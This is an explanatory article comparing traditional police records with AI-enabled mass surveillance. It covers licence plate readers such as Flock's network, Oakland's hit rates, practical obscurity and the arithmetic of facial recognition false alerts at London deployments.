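# AI-enabled mass surveillance and how it differs from traditional police records

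## What a police record was, and what a modern surveillance system adds

AI-enabled mass surveillance uses cameras and other sensors to record the general public automatically, and software to recognise what the sensors pick up and make it searchable. Police use it to look for stolen cars, missing people and suspects. A common form is the plate reader, a camera with software that turns each passing licence plate into text and stores it with the time, the place and a picture. American agencies call it an LPR or ALPR, and British ones call it ANPR. Other systems do similar things with faces, phone locations and data that companies collect and sell.

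A traditional police record concerned a particular person or event. An officer made it because something had happened or someone had come under suspicion, and a clerk filed it under a name. Anyone who wanted it later had to know the name and which station to ask.

### Cards, albums and files

In the late nineteenth century, police kept much of what they knew about offenders on Bertillon cards, named after Alphonse Bertillon, the French police official who developed a way to identify people by their body measurements. According to the Society of American Archivists' *Bertillon card*, a card held front and side photographs, a name, body measurements, identifying marks, aliases and a criminal history. Police in Grand Rapids, Michigan, measured the limbs and heads of the people they arrested until shortly after 1900, when they switched to fingerprints. In *Fingerprint Identification Cards*, the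 City of Grand Rapids Archives and Records Center arranges the surviving cards by year and then by surname, which helps a detective who has a name but not one who has only a face.

To identify someone by face, a police department needed an officer with a good memory. In St Paul, Minnesota, that was James Murnane, who ran the identification unit in the 1920s. The Saint Paul Police Historical Society repeats a claim that Murnane studied 100,000 of the unit's 130,000 photographs over 25 years, and that in a test he gave the names and records of 700 men without a mistake. Even if these numbers are exaggerated, they show that a search by appearance depended on one man's memory and could be done only while he was at work. Most rogues' galleries, as police called their collections of criminals' photographs, were also kept on a wall or in an album at a single station, according to the National Law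 Enforcement Officers Memorial Fund's *Suspect Faces, Part 1*. Thomas Byrnes, the New York police inspector who popularised the phrase, got round this by publishing photographs in a book for the general public.

Police also kept incident reports, which recorded what a victim or witness said had happened, and intelligence files, which recorded what police believed about people they had not charged. In every case, an officer had decided that the person or event was worth recording.

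### The FBI's computer

In January 1967 the FBI put some of this material on a computer. The National Crime Information Center, or NCIC, let police departments around the country consult one central set of records on things like stolen cars, stolen license plates, missing guns and wanted people. It began small, but FBI publications give different figures for its initial size. *Protecting American Streets* (2004) gives 95,000 records, with 15 state and city computers connected, while *National Crime Information Center (NCIC)* gives 356,784 records in five files.

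The first success came that May, when a New York City patrolman radioed in the plate of a suspicious parked car and learned within 90 seconds that the car had been stolen in Boston a month before.

With NCIC, police in New York could consult a Boston record as quickly as one kept down the hall, and probably more quickly. But an agency still made an entry because of a theft, a disappearance or a court order, and it remained responsible for correcting or removing that entry. A patrolman still had to choose a car and request a check on it. NCIC had no records of law-abiding drivers' cars on the same street, or of where a stolen car had been.

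By 2020 NCIC had grown to 21 files, 14 of them about people. One lists people with an outstanding arrest warrant, a judge's written order authorising police to arrest someone. In the United States a judge may issue one only on probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the suspect committed a crime. Other files cover missing people, suspected terrorists and members of violent gangs. When a query matches an entry, police call it a hit. The FBI warns that a hit is not in itself probable cause. The officer's agency must first confirm with the agency that made the entry that the record is accurate and up to date.

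### A threshold for intelligence files

A record of an arrest or a stolen car can be checked against evidence of the event, but an intelligence file may rest on a rumour, and pooling such files spreads the rumour. Federal officials still wanted to pool them because a loan-sharking or drug-trafficking network can involve many people over a wide area. Their compromise is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criminal Intelligence Systems Operating Policies* (2009), usually called 28 CFR Part 23, which binds intelligence systems federally funded under a 1968 crime-control act.

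Under Part 23, an agency may enter a person in such a system only on reasonable suspicion of involvement in crime, and the information must bear on that crime. Reasonable suspicion is a lower bar than probable cause. It requires enough facts to give a trained officer "a basis to believe that there is a reasonable possibility" that the person is involved in a definable criminal activity. The agency may not record a person's political, religious or social views unless they relate directly to criminal conduct that police reasonably suspect the person of. Whoever runs the system must log who outside it received a record, when and why. An agency can't keep a record for more than five years without a fresh review. A new home address isn't enough to renew a record, according to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* from the National Criminal Intelligence Resource Center, which trains police in the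 rule. The agency must still suspect the person of current criminal activity.

These restraints are meaningful, but they cover only a small part of what police keep. NCIRC lists arrest blotters, incident reports, field interview cards, criminal histories and tips among the records that fall outside the rule, and NCIRC's *1993 Revision and Commentary* (1993) also excludes fingerprint systems. Once police have established that a gang is a criminal organisation and entered it in the database, they may also add its members without separate suspicion of each.

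License plate reads, each a stored sighting of one vehicle by one plate reader, may also fall outside the rules for intelligence and criminal history records until somebody copies them into a case file. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *License Plate Reader Policy Development Template* (2017), guidance that the Justice Department funded but did not make official policy, classes reads as neither type of record because a plate, a time and a place don't identify anyone until an investigator connects them to a person. Under that reasoning, a rule based on suspicion of individuals doesn't restrict a system that records people before anyone suspects them.

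### Practical obscurity

For a long time, most people's best protection against their own records was that the records were hard to find. This is called practical obscurity, a term that became known through a dispute over a rap sheet, the FBI's summary of a person's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. By the late 1980s the FBI held rap sheets on more than 24 million people, and it normally kept each one until its subject turned 80.

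A CBS news correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press requested the criminal records of four members of the Medico family under the Freedom of Information Act and, according to the Reporters Committee's account, sued in 1979. The Pennsylvania Crime Commission had described the family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organised crime figures, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released its data on three of the Medicos after they died, but refused to release anything on the fourth, Charles, even though the journalists had narrowed their request to matters of public record. The journalists argued that arrests and convictions are public events documented by courts, so releasing a list of them would not invade anyone's privacy.

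When journalists sought Charles Medico's criminal record, an appeals court saw very little privacy interest in a compilation of public records. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), and no justice dissented. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the Court that privacy includes a person's control over how far information spreads, since almost every fact about anyone is known to somebody. He thought compiling hard-to-find records plainly changes the privacy interest in them, because searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country is very different from consulting "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". If the facts had been freely available, he reasoned, the government would not have needed to pay for preparing and indexing the files, and the journalists would have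 had no reason to ask for them. He also noted that a computer can hold for decades what "would otherwise have surely been forgotten". The Court weighed this privacy interest against the purpose of the Freedom of Information Act, which is to show citizens what their government is doing, and found that Medico's record would have shown them nothing about that.

The Court was only interpreting an exemption in a disclosure law, and in a footnote it distinguished that question from whether the Constitution protects the same privacy interest. The decision didn't restrict the police, and the FBI kept its rap sheets and continued to exchange them with other agencies. The government itself supplied the phrase "practical obscurity", as a reason for denying the press access.

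But the reasoning applies well beyond rap sheets. A drive to work is as public as a conviction, but it used to be far harder to look up afterwards, because courthouses kept records of convictions while nobody recorded which cars went down which street.

### From Britain, a camera that reads

In 1976 the Police Scientific Development Branch, a British government research unit, invented the plate reader that made such a record possible, and it had prototypes working by 1979. Trials followed on the A1 road and at the Dartford Tunnel, and in 1981 police made the first arrest after a reader detected a stolen car. The equipment stayed expensive and hard to set up until the 1990s, when cheaper software that ran on ordinary computers made it practical to put readers in patrol cars. By the early 2000s police were also storing reads to help investigate crimes discovered later. After robbers shot and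 killed Sharon Beshenivsky, a police constable, in Bradford in November 2005, the cameras helped police identify the getaway car and follow its movements. Britain later built a national network of readers.

### One car past one camera

A modern system works in five steps: sensing, recognition, storage, linking, and searching or alerting. Suppose Ana, who is of no interest to the police, drives past a plate reader mounted on a streetlight at 8:14 on a Tuesday morning.

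The camera photographs her car because it is there. AAMVA's *License Plate Reader Program Best Practices Guide* (2025), from the association of North American motor vehicle agencies, explains that such cameras often use infrared light so they work in the dark, and every US state now uses reflective plates. The picture usually shows more than the plate. The *ALPR Primer*, from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, mentions the car's make and model, its immediate surroundings and the people inside.

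Next, software finds the plate in the image, separates its characters and converts them to text, a technique called optical character recognition. It's a modest piece of AI, and every later step depends on it. Somebody would have to look at a photograph of Ana's car to learn anything from it, whereas a computer can compare a short string of text with millions of others.

The system then saves the text with the date, time, GPS position and picture as Ana's read. How long the read is kept depends on where she lives. According to Police Magazine, the American Civil Liberties Union collected data from agencies in 38 states and found that some deleted their records within days or weeks, some kept them for years, and others had no deletion policy.

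So far the read identifies only a car. An officer can identify Ana by looking up the plate in the registration records. Plates are meant to make this possible. AAMVA describes a 1905 debate in the Maine senate in which one senator backed compulsory number plates so that people could identify a driver whose automobile had frightened a horse. The Bureau of Justice Assistance is right that a read on its own identifies nobody, but that is not very reassuring when the next lookup does. The read can also be linked to Ana's reads from other cameras and to records about her in other databases.

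The last step depends on whether police already want the car. For an alert, the software compares each new plate with a hot list of plates police are looking for, such as those of stolen cars. (The equivalent for faces is a watchlist.) The entries can come from missing-child alerts or from NCIC, and the FBI itself compares plates with NCIC, according to *Automated License Plate Readers (FBI)* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group. If Ana's plate matches an entry, the system reports a hit. An officer should then check the plate by eye, as a New York state trooper quoted by the Bureau of Justice Assistance pointed out. Alerts don't strictly require storage, because a system could discard every plate that doesn't match the hot list.

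Searching past movements requires stored data. Weeks later, a detective can enter Ana's plate number to see where cameras recorded her car, or search without a plate number for every car that passed the streetlight between eight and half past. This works even if nobody suspected her on the Tuesday. Police value this ability highly. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's list of successes includes a case from a 2016 press release in which historical and commercial plate data helped locate a suspect in the hit-and-run death of a nine-year-old girl.

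The union for Los Angeles police officers has argued in Police Magazine that plate readers do "nothing more than what officers have been doing manually". That is close to true of alerts, apart from their volume. The New York patrolman of 1967 also looked at a plate and asked about it, but he kept no list of the cars he walked past. The table below uses the plate reader to represent modern systems generally.

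| | Traditional police record | Modern surveillance system |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | People whom police arrested, suspected or were looking for, and people involved in an incident | Everyone who passes a sensor |
| What triggers the record | An event, or an officer's suspicion | Passing the sensor |
| How police find it | By name or number, in the right agency's files; after 1967, partly through a national computer | By plate, place, time or appearance, across all the cameras the searcher can reach |
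| What police can infer | That someone had dealings with the police, and what officers wrote down about it | Where a car was and when; from many reads, its driver's habits |
| What it costs | Staff time for every entry and most searches | A large outlay on cameras, networks and staff, then very little for each further read or search |

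## Recording everyone who passes

Ana's plate went into a police database because she drove down a street with a camera on it. Recording people without any prior reason to suspect them is called suspicionless collection. Oakland's police department does this with plate readers, which work by "automatically and indiscriminately scanning all license plates" in public view, according to the policy printed in the *Meeting Agenda* (2026) of the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, a city body that reviews surveillance equipment.

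Targeted surveillance starts with a suspect. Detectives who follow a man's car or put a tracker on it have already decided he is worth the effort, and they learn little about anyone else. At a roadside check for drunk drivers, police stop people they have no reason to suspect, perhaps hundreds in an evening. But an officer who smells no alcohol and waves a driver on usually writes nothing down. Like the roadside check, a plate reader covers people police have no reason to suspect, but it keeps a record of every car that passes.

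### What a read contains and where it goes

Much of the public evidence about American plate readers concerns Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017 that leases cameras to police and private customers. Flock Safety says each read holds the plate's number and state, pictures of the plate and vehicle, the vehicle's colour and make, the date, the time and the camera's location. *Automated License Plate Readers*, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, adds damage, bumper stickers and sometimes the driver and passengers. Flock Safety's *How Flock Protects* states that the company collects no driver information or facial recognition data. Both accounts can be true, since a photograph may show a face that no software analyses.

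Some plate readers are mounted on patrol cars, where they also record parked vehicles. In a practice called gridding, an officer drives up and down every block of a neighbourhood to record every plate in case it helps with a future investigation.

A department can keep its reads on its own computers, but a vendor such as Flock or Motorola Solutions usually hosts them. Flock uses Amazon's cloud. The customer sets how long each read is kept, and Amazon's software then deletes it automatically, according to *How Does Flock Handle License Plate Data Deletion?* (Colwell, 2026), a guide by a Flock executive. Flock's default is now seven days, down from 30. San Jose, California, first kept all its reads for a year, then switched to 30 days, according to the Institute for Justice, a law firm critical of the city's cameras.

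Flock Safety lets each department's administrator share its plate reads with one other department, every department within a set distance, the whole state or the whole country. While sharing is on, an officer in another town can type in a plate and get the results without asking the department that recorded them. A nationwide search requires a complete plate number and covers only departments that have joined the nationwide scheme. Flock Safety also requires a reason for every search, and has disabled the nationwide tool in states such as California that forbid sharing across state lines.

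Oakland gives outside agencies access if they fill in a form promising to search only when they have a legal right and an investigative need, and to record the offence and case number. Its list for 2025 names 68 of them, including the state parks service and the state fire agency. In neighbouring San Jose, outsiders do most of the searching. Between June 2024 and June 2025 San Jose's own officers searched the city's reads 261,711 times, while other California agencies searched them nearly 4 million times, EFF found. One query can cover many cities at once and presumably counts in each city's log, so this doesn't mean that police made 4 million inquiries about San Jose. It does mean that most searches of San Jose drivers' movements came from people who don't answer to San Jose. (Some officers have misused this access, as a later section describes.)

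Flock Safety and its critics disagree about whether all this amounts to a national database. Flock says that "no such database exists", because each customer owns its data. The ACLU of South Dakota, a branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, calls it "a massive nationwide database". Flock has a point about ownership, but that makes little difference to an officer who can search cameras across the country from one screen. Ownership also gives customers less control than it suggests, because Flock's default contract lets the company share reads even when a police department has opted out of sharing, as the ACLU's Jay Stanley (2025) pointed out in *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out*.

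Private cameras feed the same system. Flock's first customers were homeowners' associations, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Shopping centres and hardware chains have since installed readers too. Private customers can choose to share their reads with the police, but Flock says it never lets them search police reads.

Motorola's subsidiary Digital Recognition Network gets its license plate reads by contracting with repossession companies, whose drivers carry readers while they look for cars to seize. It sells the reads to police, immigration authorities, insurers and private investigators, so a police department that owns no cameras can buy access. The federal Drug Enforcement Administration also runs a database that combines reads from federal, state and local agencies.

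### How large the networks are

Vendors don't publish the locations of their cameras, so outsiders depend on what the companies tell journalists and on maps made by volunteers. Flock gave totals to the Washington Post and to Axios, which reported them in *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). The campaign group Young Americans for Liberty repeats the Post's figures on a site opposed to the cameras. The best-known volunteer map is DeFlock, whose count appears in SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026). The British figures are older and come from the British police's public website.

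| What is counted | Figure | Date | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock cameras in the US | Over 120,000 | August 2026 | Vendor, through Axios |
| Reads by Flock cameras | About 20 billion a month | August 2026 | Vendor, through Young Americans for Liberty |
| US plate readers of all makes | 133,607, about 110,000 of them Flock's | August 2026 | Critics' map, through SlashGear |
| US police agencies using Flock | 7,000 of more than 17,000 | Undated | ASIS International |
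| British police readers | About 11,000 | Page archived January 2020 | British police website |
| Reads by British police readers | About 50 million a day, or 1.5 billion a month | Page archived January 2020 | British police website |

The critics count fewer Flock cameras than the company does, so they don't seem to be exaggerating. Besides Flock's cameras, their map shows around 24,000 readers from all of its competitors combined, including Motorola, Axon and Rekor. The map is probably incomplete, because it can't easily capture readers mounted on vehicles. According to an August 2026 news headline listed by the Institute for Justice, one private network of readers on tow trucks has made 9 billion scans in total.

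Twenty billion reads a month is nearly 60 for every person in the United States. The figure comes from a company with an interest in appearing large, but it is plausible. It works out to about 5,500 reads per camera per day, close to the roughly 6,000 implied by Oakland's police report.

Flock's American network makes roughly 13 times as many reads as the British one did, but it may not hold many more at any one time. Britain keeps reads for a year in a single national database, which comes to about 18 billion at 50 million a day. Flock would hold about 20 billion if every customer kept reads for 30 days, and fewer than 5 billion if they all used the seven-day default.

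It is hard to tell how fast the American networks are still growing. More than 450 Flock customers had cancelled by October 2026, by EFF's count. A Flock spokesperson told TechSpot (2026) that new city contracts had outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one that year, but didn't give the number of new customers. In December the company cut 28% of its staff after growing more slowly than it expected, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). Some cities that cancel their Flock contracts switch to a competitor instead of giving up the cameras. Several competitors are now trying to win Flock's customers, as WNYC's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* describes.

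### A month in Oakland

Oakland's police publish enough to show how much of what they record concerns anyone they are looking for. In 2025 their 290 cameras made 638,747,333 reads, and the software matched 1,099,837 of these to a hot list. Dividing by twelve gives an average month:

- 53,228,944 reads
- 91,653 hits, which is 0.17% of the reads, or one in 581
- 53,137,291 reads that matched nothing

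Because Oakland keeps reads for 30 days, it has roughly 53 million of these non-hits in storage at any time.

The same car passes many cameras, so the 53 million reads don't represent 53 million people. Flock Safety's *Oakland CA PD*, a public page of statistics, listed 1,450,058 vehicles detected over 30 days. If that figure counts each vehicle once, as it appears to, the cameras read the average vehicle about 37 times in a month. Many of those vehicles must only have been passing through, so the cameras could easily read the car of someone who commutes across Oakland every day more often than that.

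The number of hits also overstates how many wanted cars there were. One stolen plate can set off a hit at every camera it passes, and some hits are misreads, which the next section covers. In Oakland, stolen plates produced 620,331 of the year's hits and stolen vehicles another 33,235, together 59% of the total. The system still counts these hits, but the department has switched off alerts for them because it doesn't have enough officers to respond.

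Other places report similarly small shares. In San Jose, about 0.25% of some 360 million images matched a hot list in 2024, according to a legal complaint against the city quoted in Reason (2026). EFF reports 0.05%, from a 2021 study of 63 California agencies. A British trial in 2003 and 2004 had a much higher rate, 3.9% of 28 million plates, but police were also looking for untaxed and uninsured cars. The share therefore depends heavily on what police put on the list.

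Live alerts, unlike the network's other function, don't require police to keep non-hits, because a read that doesn't match the hot list has no further use for alerts. Oakland could delete each of its 53 million monthly non-hits within seconds and still get all 91,653 hits. According to EFF, some agencies keep reads for as little as three minutes, which is ample time for an alert. As a technical safeguard, a system could even discard non-hits inside the camera.

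Retrospective search means looking up where a person or vehicle was before anyone had a reason to watch it. Police do need the non-hits for this, because they are the only record of a car that wasn't on a hot list when it passed the camera. Oakland's detectives typically start with the place of a crime, search the nearby cameras for cars that were there at the time, and then put the likely one on a hot list so that the next camera it passes will alert them. In one armed robbery in 2025, the robbers had switched the plate on their car. An alert could not have revealed the car's true identity, but police worked it out from earlier records of the car, which led them to one of the robbers.

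The San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR)* (2025) reports that police made more than 140,000 investigative searches in 2024 and that these searches played a key role in 294 cases. Oakland's public page lists 1,672 searches and 92,964 hits over the same 30 days, or about one search for every 32,000 plate reads.

### Deciding to look after the fact

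Detectives have always consulted old records for new purposes. A burglar's card from 1905 might help solve a burglary in 1910, but the card existed only because police had a reason to make it, which was his arrest. Retrospective search uses records made before anyone had a reason to record that particular person, and such a reason may never arise.

Physical surveillance has the same limit as the filing cabinet. Police can start following Ana once they suspect her, but that won't show them where she went the Tuesday before. They can ask her neighbours, who usually don't remember much. To collect the same records by hand, Oakland would have had to post an officer at each of 290 camera sites, day and night, writing down a plate every 14 seconds, and then employ clerks to file each slip by plate, place and time. No department would have done this to help solve a few crimes it didn't yet know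 about.

Recording everyone who passes changes when a suspicion requirement can apply. Under the federal rule for criminal intelligence systems, police need reasonable suspicion before they enter information about a person. Oakland's plate-reader policy requires it only before an officer searches stored plate reads. By then the city has recorded every passing car, so a driver's protection depends on the officer following the policy and the city deleting reads on time.

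Arguably, none of this is new. Shops have had cameras for decades, and telephone companies kept lists of everyone's calls for billing. These records included people whom nobody suspected, and detectives could search them after a crime. The City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* states that Flock's cameras "capture less data than toll cameras".

Unlike traditional police files, plate-reader records cover people who aren't suspected of anything, but businesses kept records like that long before police did. A phone bill can also reveal more about someone than a few sightings of their car. These older records didn't work like a plate-reader network because each business kept its own, for its own purposes. A detective had to guess which shop had a useful camera, get there before the tape was reused, persuade the owner to hand it over and then watch it. A phone company could list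 a customer's calls, but police couldn't use its bills to find out which cars had been outside a bank.

Police still do some of their work this way. In April 2026, Oakland police investigating a fatal hit-and-run asked for footage from cameras that the public works department uses to catch people dumping rubbish. They specified several locations and times on a single day, and the request appeared on the agenda of the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission. By contrast, police can search the plate readers with only a reason from a drop-down menu and a case number, and one search can cover all 290 cameras.

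The comparison with shop cameras also weakens as shops join the network. When a hardware store shares the number-plate reads from its car park with police, a detective no longer has to know that the store has a camera.

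## Identifying people and cars by resemblance

A detective can search millions of pictures only if software has already identified the people and cars in them. The software can usually identify a car by its plate, but it has to identify a person by their face. Both methods depend on how alike two images look, whereas a clerk searching paper records only had to read the name on a card.

### From a face to a score

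Facial recognition software first detects each face in a picture, crops it and straightens it. A neural network, a program that developers train on examples instead of writing rule by rule, then converts the face into a list of numbers called an embedding, often several hundred numbers long. During training, developers adjust the network until photographs of the same person produce similar lists and those of different people produce dissimilar ones. SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, like many news reports, mentions the distance between the eyes and nose. That describes Bertillon's method better than a modern network, because developers don't specify what the network measures. People usually can't put into words what a single number in an embedding means.

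The software calculates a similarity score for two embeddings. One common method is to multiply the lists together, number by number, and add up the results. In a simplified example with only three numbers per embedding, suppose a wanted man's mugshot has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0). A face in the street with the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0) scores 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96. Another face, with the embedding (0, 0.6, 0.8), scores 0 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.36.

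The system's operator sets a threshold, the score at which the software reports a match. With a threshold of 0.7, the first face matches the wanted man and the second doesn't. A lower threshold finds more wanted people whose pictures are poor, but it also picks out more strangers who look like them.

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs the best-known tests of this software. According to its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), every algorithm has its own scale, so similarity scores from different vendors' products can't be compared. A score is also not a probability, so a similarity of 93% doesn't mean there is a 93% chance that two pictures show the same person.

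If a clerk looked up a name and the drawer held no card under it, the search produced nothing. The clerk could still pull the wrong card, because two men might share a name and suspects gave false ones, which is why Bertillon cards had a space for aliases. A search by resemblance, however, can always produce somebody, because some face in the collection must be the most similar. In a search without a threshold, which NIST calls an "investigation", the software lists the closest faces for a person to review, whether or not the culprit is among them. Enlarging the collection, or gallery, raises the chance that it includes the culprit, but doesn't solve this problem, because it also adds more people who look like the culprit.

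### Checking one identity or searching thousands

At a passport gate, software compares a traveller's face with the one photograph in their passport, while a police camera compares each face with everyone on a watchlist. Both tasks use the same embeddings and scores, but they need very different levels of accuracy.

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly calls a match. Slides by Grother, a NIST scientist, chart how often algorithms miss a true match when the threshold allows one false match in a million comparisons. That rate is excellent for a passport gate, where an impostor gets only one comparison. But checking a passer-by against a watchlist of 18,000 takes 18,000 comparisons, which raises the chance of a false match to about 1.8%, or one person in 56. At one false match per million comparisons, a single search of 12 million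 mugshots would produce about a dozen false matches.

For a whole crowd, the calculation is:

expected false matches = faces scanned × watchlist size × false match rate

### A day at Carnival

On 31 August 2026, London's Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition at four sites around the Notting Hill Carnival. The force's log of every deployment, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), records an estimated 164,956 faces and a watchlist of 18,681 entries. Checking each face against each entry takes about 3.08 billion comparisons. If one comparison in a million produced a false match, officers would have had more than 3,000 false matches to deal with that day.

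Software for this purpose is far better, as it has to be. Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, tested one such product in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). With a watchlist of 18,000 and a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the laboratory expects one false alert for every 5,700 people who aren't on the list. (British police call a hit on a face an alert.) Each person's face is compared with all 18,000 on the list, so the false match rate is about one in 100 million comparisons. At one false alert per 5,700 people, the Carnival crowd would produce roughly 30.

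Whether 30 is a lot depends on how many alerts are right:

share of alerts that are right = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts)

The number of true alerts depends on the base rate, the share of people scanned who are on the watchlist. Suppose 100 people on the list walk past, or about one face in 1,650. The software recognises 89% of them, so officers get 89 true alerts. They also get 30 false ones, so 75% of the alerts are right. If only ten people on the list walk past, the software works just as well and still produces about 30 false alerts, but it produces only nine true ones, so 23% of the alerts are right.

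The table below repeats the calculation for other thresholds, using the laboratory's error rates and the Carnival crowd.

| Threshold | Watchlisted people recognised | Expected false alerts | Alerts that are right if 100 watchlisted people pass | Alerts that are right if 10 pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 206 | 31% | 4% |
| 50 | 92% | 90 | 50% | 9% |
| 55 | 89% | 30 | 75% | 23% |
| 60 | 87% | 9 | 91% | 50% |

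Police can therefore greatly reduce false alerts if they accept missing a few more wanted people. The College of Policing, which sets professional guidance in England and Wales, suggests keeping false alerts below one in 1,000 faces. That limit would still allow about 165 false alerts in a crowd this size.

The real Carnival deployment did much better than the table's figures. The system produced 124 alerts, and police classed one as false. They made 71 arrests and took no action after 44 of the alerts. The Met uses software from a different company, NEC, with its own scale and a threshold of 0.64. The laboratory's estimate for Corsight is also rough, because it rests on only seven false alerts, all set off by three people. The formula gives only an average, which hides this kind of variation between people. Someone who closely resembles a person on the watchlist may set off an alert every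 time they pass a camera, while most people never will.

The British Transport Police's scans at London stations show the effect of a low base rate. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against facial recognition, reports in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that the police had scanned more than 330,000 faces by June 2026, with one false alert and no correct ones. The error rate was very low, yet the only alert was wrong. Software that looks for suspicious behaviour has the same problem, and its targets are usually defined much more vaguely.

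### London's record

The Met has scanned more faces in 2026 than in the whole period covered by its last annual report. The older figures below come from that report, as cited in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* and Jacques (2025), *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*. The newer figures are totalled from the entries in the Met's log.

| | September 2024 to September 2025 | January to 16 October 2026 |
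|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 203 | 295 |
| Faces scanned | Over 3 million | About 4.65 million |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 2,880 |
| Confirmed false alerts | 10 | 17 |
| Arrests | 962 | 1,500 |

In 2026, there was about one false alert for every 274,000 faces, and more than 99% of alerts were right. Officers recorded about 50 alerts as true without confirming them. Even if all 50 had been wrong, about 98% of alerts would still have been right.

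These results are good partly because of where the police put the cameras. Most deployments are in what the Met calls crime hotspots, where about one face in 1,600 set off a true alert. If the Met scanned everyone in London, it would presumably find a lower proportion of wanted people, and a larger share of its alerts would be false. The log also can't show how many people on the watchlist walked past without setting off an alert.

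### Test photographs and street video

Laboratory accuracy is still improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that its software ranked first at searching mugshots in NIST's August 2026 results, including in a gallery of 12 million people. The company also cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40% from the version it submitted in 2025. In the slides, Grother shows similarly sustained gains by another vendor between 2017 and 2026, but also warns about agencies that keep using old algorithms. Police forces using software they bought several years ago don't get this year's accuracy.

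Mugshots are also easy for face recognition software to match, because the subject stands still and faces the camera. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false negatives, in which software fails to match two photographs of the same person, depend heavily on image quality.

The National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's software on video from the street. In 2022, organisers mixed 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies but including some police cadets, into the crowds at five real deployments in London and Cardiff. Most volunteers walked past the cameras about ten times. The laboratory later ran the saved video through the software and compared the volunteers with about 180,000 custody photographs. It used a list ten times longer than the Met's so that there would be enough false alerts to count.

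At a threshold of 55, the software recognised volunteers on 84% of their passes on one day in Oxford Street and 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. The gap between groups sorted by ethnicity and gender was slightly smaller than the gap between those days, ranging from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men. Part of the gap between groups arose because more Black volunteers walked on the Piccadilly Circus day, when recognition was best. The volunteers were told not to look down at their phones as they approached, which police can't require of a crowd.

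Some groups set off false alerts more often than others. At a threshold of 50, ten volunteers, none of them white, set off 21 false alerts. Black women set off false alerts on 2.67% of passes. Scaled down to a watchlist of 18,000, that is about one in 375, well above the College of Policing's limit, and the laboratory judged the software inequitable at that setting. At 55 it judged the software equitable, because the differences were no longer statistically significant. But only seven false alerts remained, set off by two Black people and one Asian person. That is too few alerts to reveal any but an enormous difference, so although a higher threshold certainly protects everyone better, the test doesn't establish that it protects everyone equally.

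Eight of the ten false alerts in the Met's annual report involved Black people, and the force wrote that the imbalance wasn't statistically significant. Whether it was depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about once in 18 times. If a third were, it would happen about once in 300. An uneven watchlist could also cause the imbalance, since a Black passer-by has more chances to resemble someone on a list with many Black faces, and so to be stopped by police.

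Essex Police halted its live deployments of Corsight's facial recognition software because of possible accuracy and bias problems, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. The force had used the system 77 times by then, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*.

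### Misread plates and similar cars

Plate readers also work by resemblance, picking the letter or digit that best fits each shape on the plate. CBS News found that glare or a misaligned camera can cause misreads. A single wrong character can make the software match an ordinary car's plate to one reported stolen.

Most misreads do no harm because the incorrect plate number isn't on the hot list. Suppose, for illustration, that software misread one plate in 1,000. Oakland's cameras would then make about 53,000 misreads in an average month. If one in 1,000 of those matched a plate on the hot list, officers would get 53 false hits. That is a small fraction of Oakland's 91,653 monthly hits, but each one could lead police to stop a driver who has done nothing wrong.

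When a plate is muddy, missing or switched, or a witness caught only part of it, police can search by the make, colour, dents or bumper stickers that the software recorded with each read. In a comment on Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026), a reader described helping police find a pickup this way without software some 30 years ago. The pickup was weaving across a Utah interstate, and the reader phoned in its make and part of its plate. Police stopped the driver, who failed a sobriety test.

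That tip worked because the truck was still on the road and still weaving. A search of stored records for a grey saloon with a dented door may return several cars, and the resemblance doesn't show which of them, if any, was at the crime. Police also use these searches to look for more than vehicles. Schneier writes that some refer to a target's race or signs of political affiliation.

### Only a lead

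Police usually respond to worries about errors by saying that a match is only a lead. An officer is supposed to check it before acting, just as the FBI tells officers to confirm an NCIC hit. If that always happened, a false match would waste some police time and perhaps lead to a short, awkward conversation.

During a trial of fixed live facial recognition cameras in Croydon, London, more than 470,000 people passed and the system produced one false alert. Officers briefly stopped the person before establishing that the match was wrong, according to Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot*. The Metropolitan Police says it has never arrested anyone because of a false alert from its live system. Its officers can check a match on the spot because the person is in front of them and can show identification. A detective with a still from a shop's camera has only a picture,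 and the person in it may not be in the gallery of photos being searched.

Detroit police used a face recognition search in a carjacking case and arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* recounts that they held her for 11 hours, although surveillance footage showed the carjacker wasn't pregnant. The police could say they hadn't relied on the software alone, because they had also used a photo lineup.

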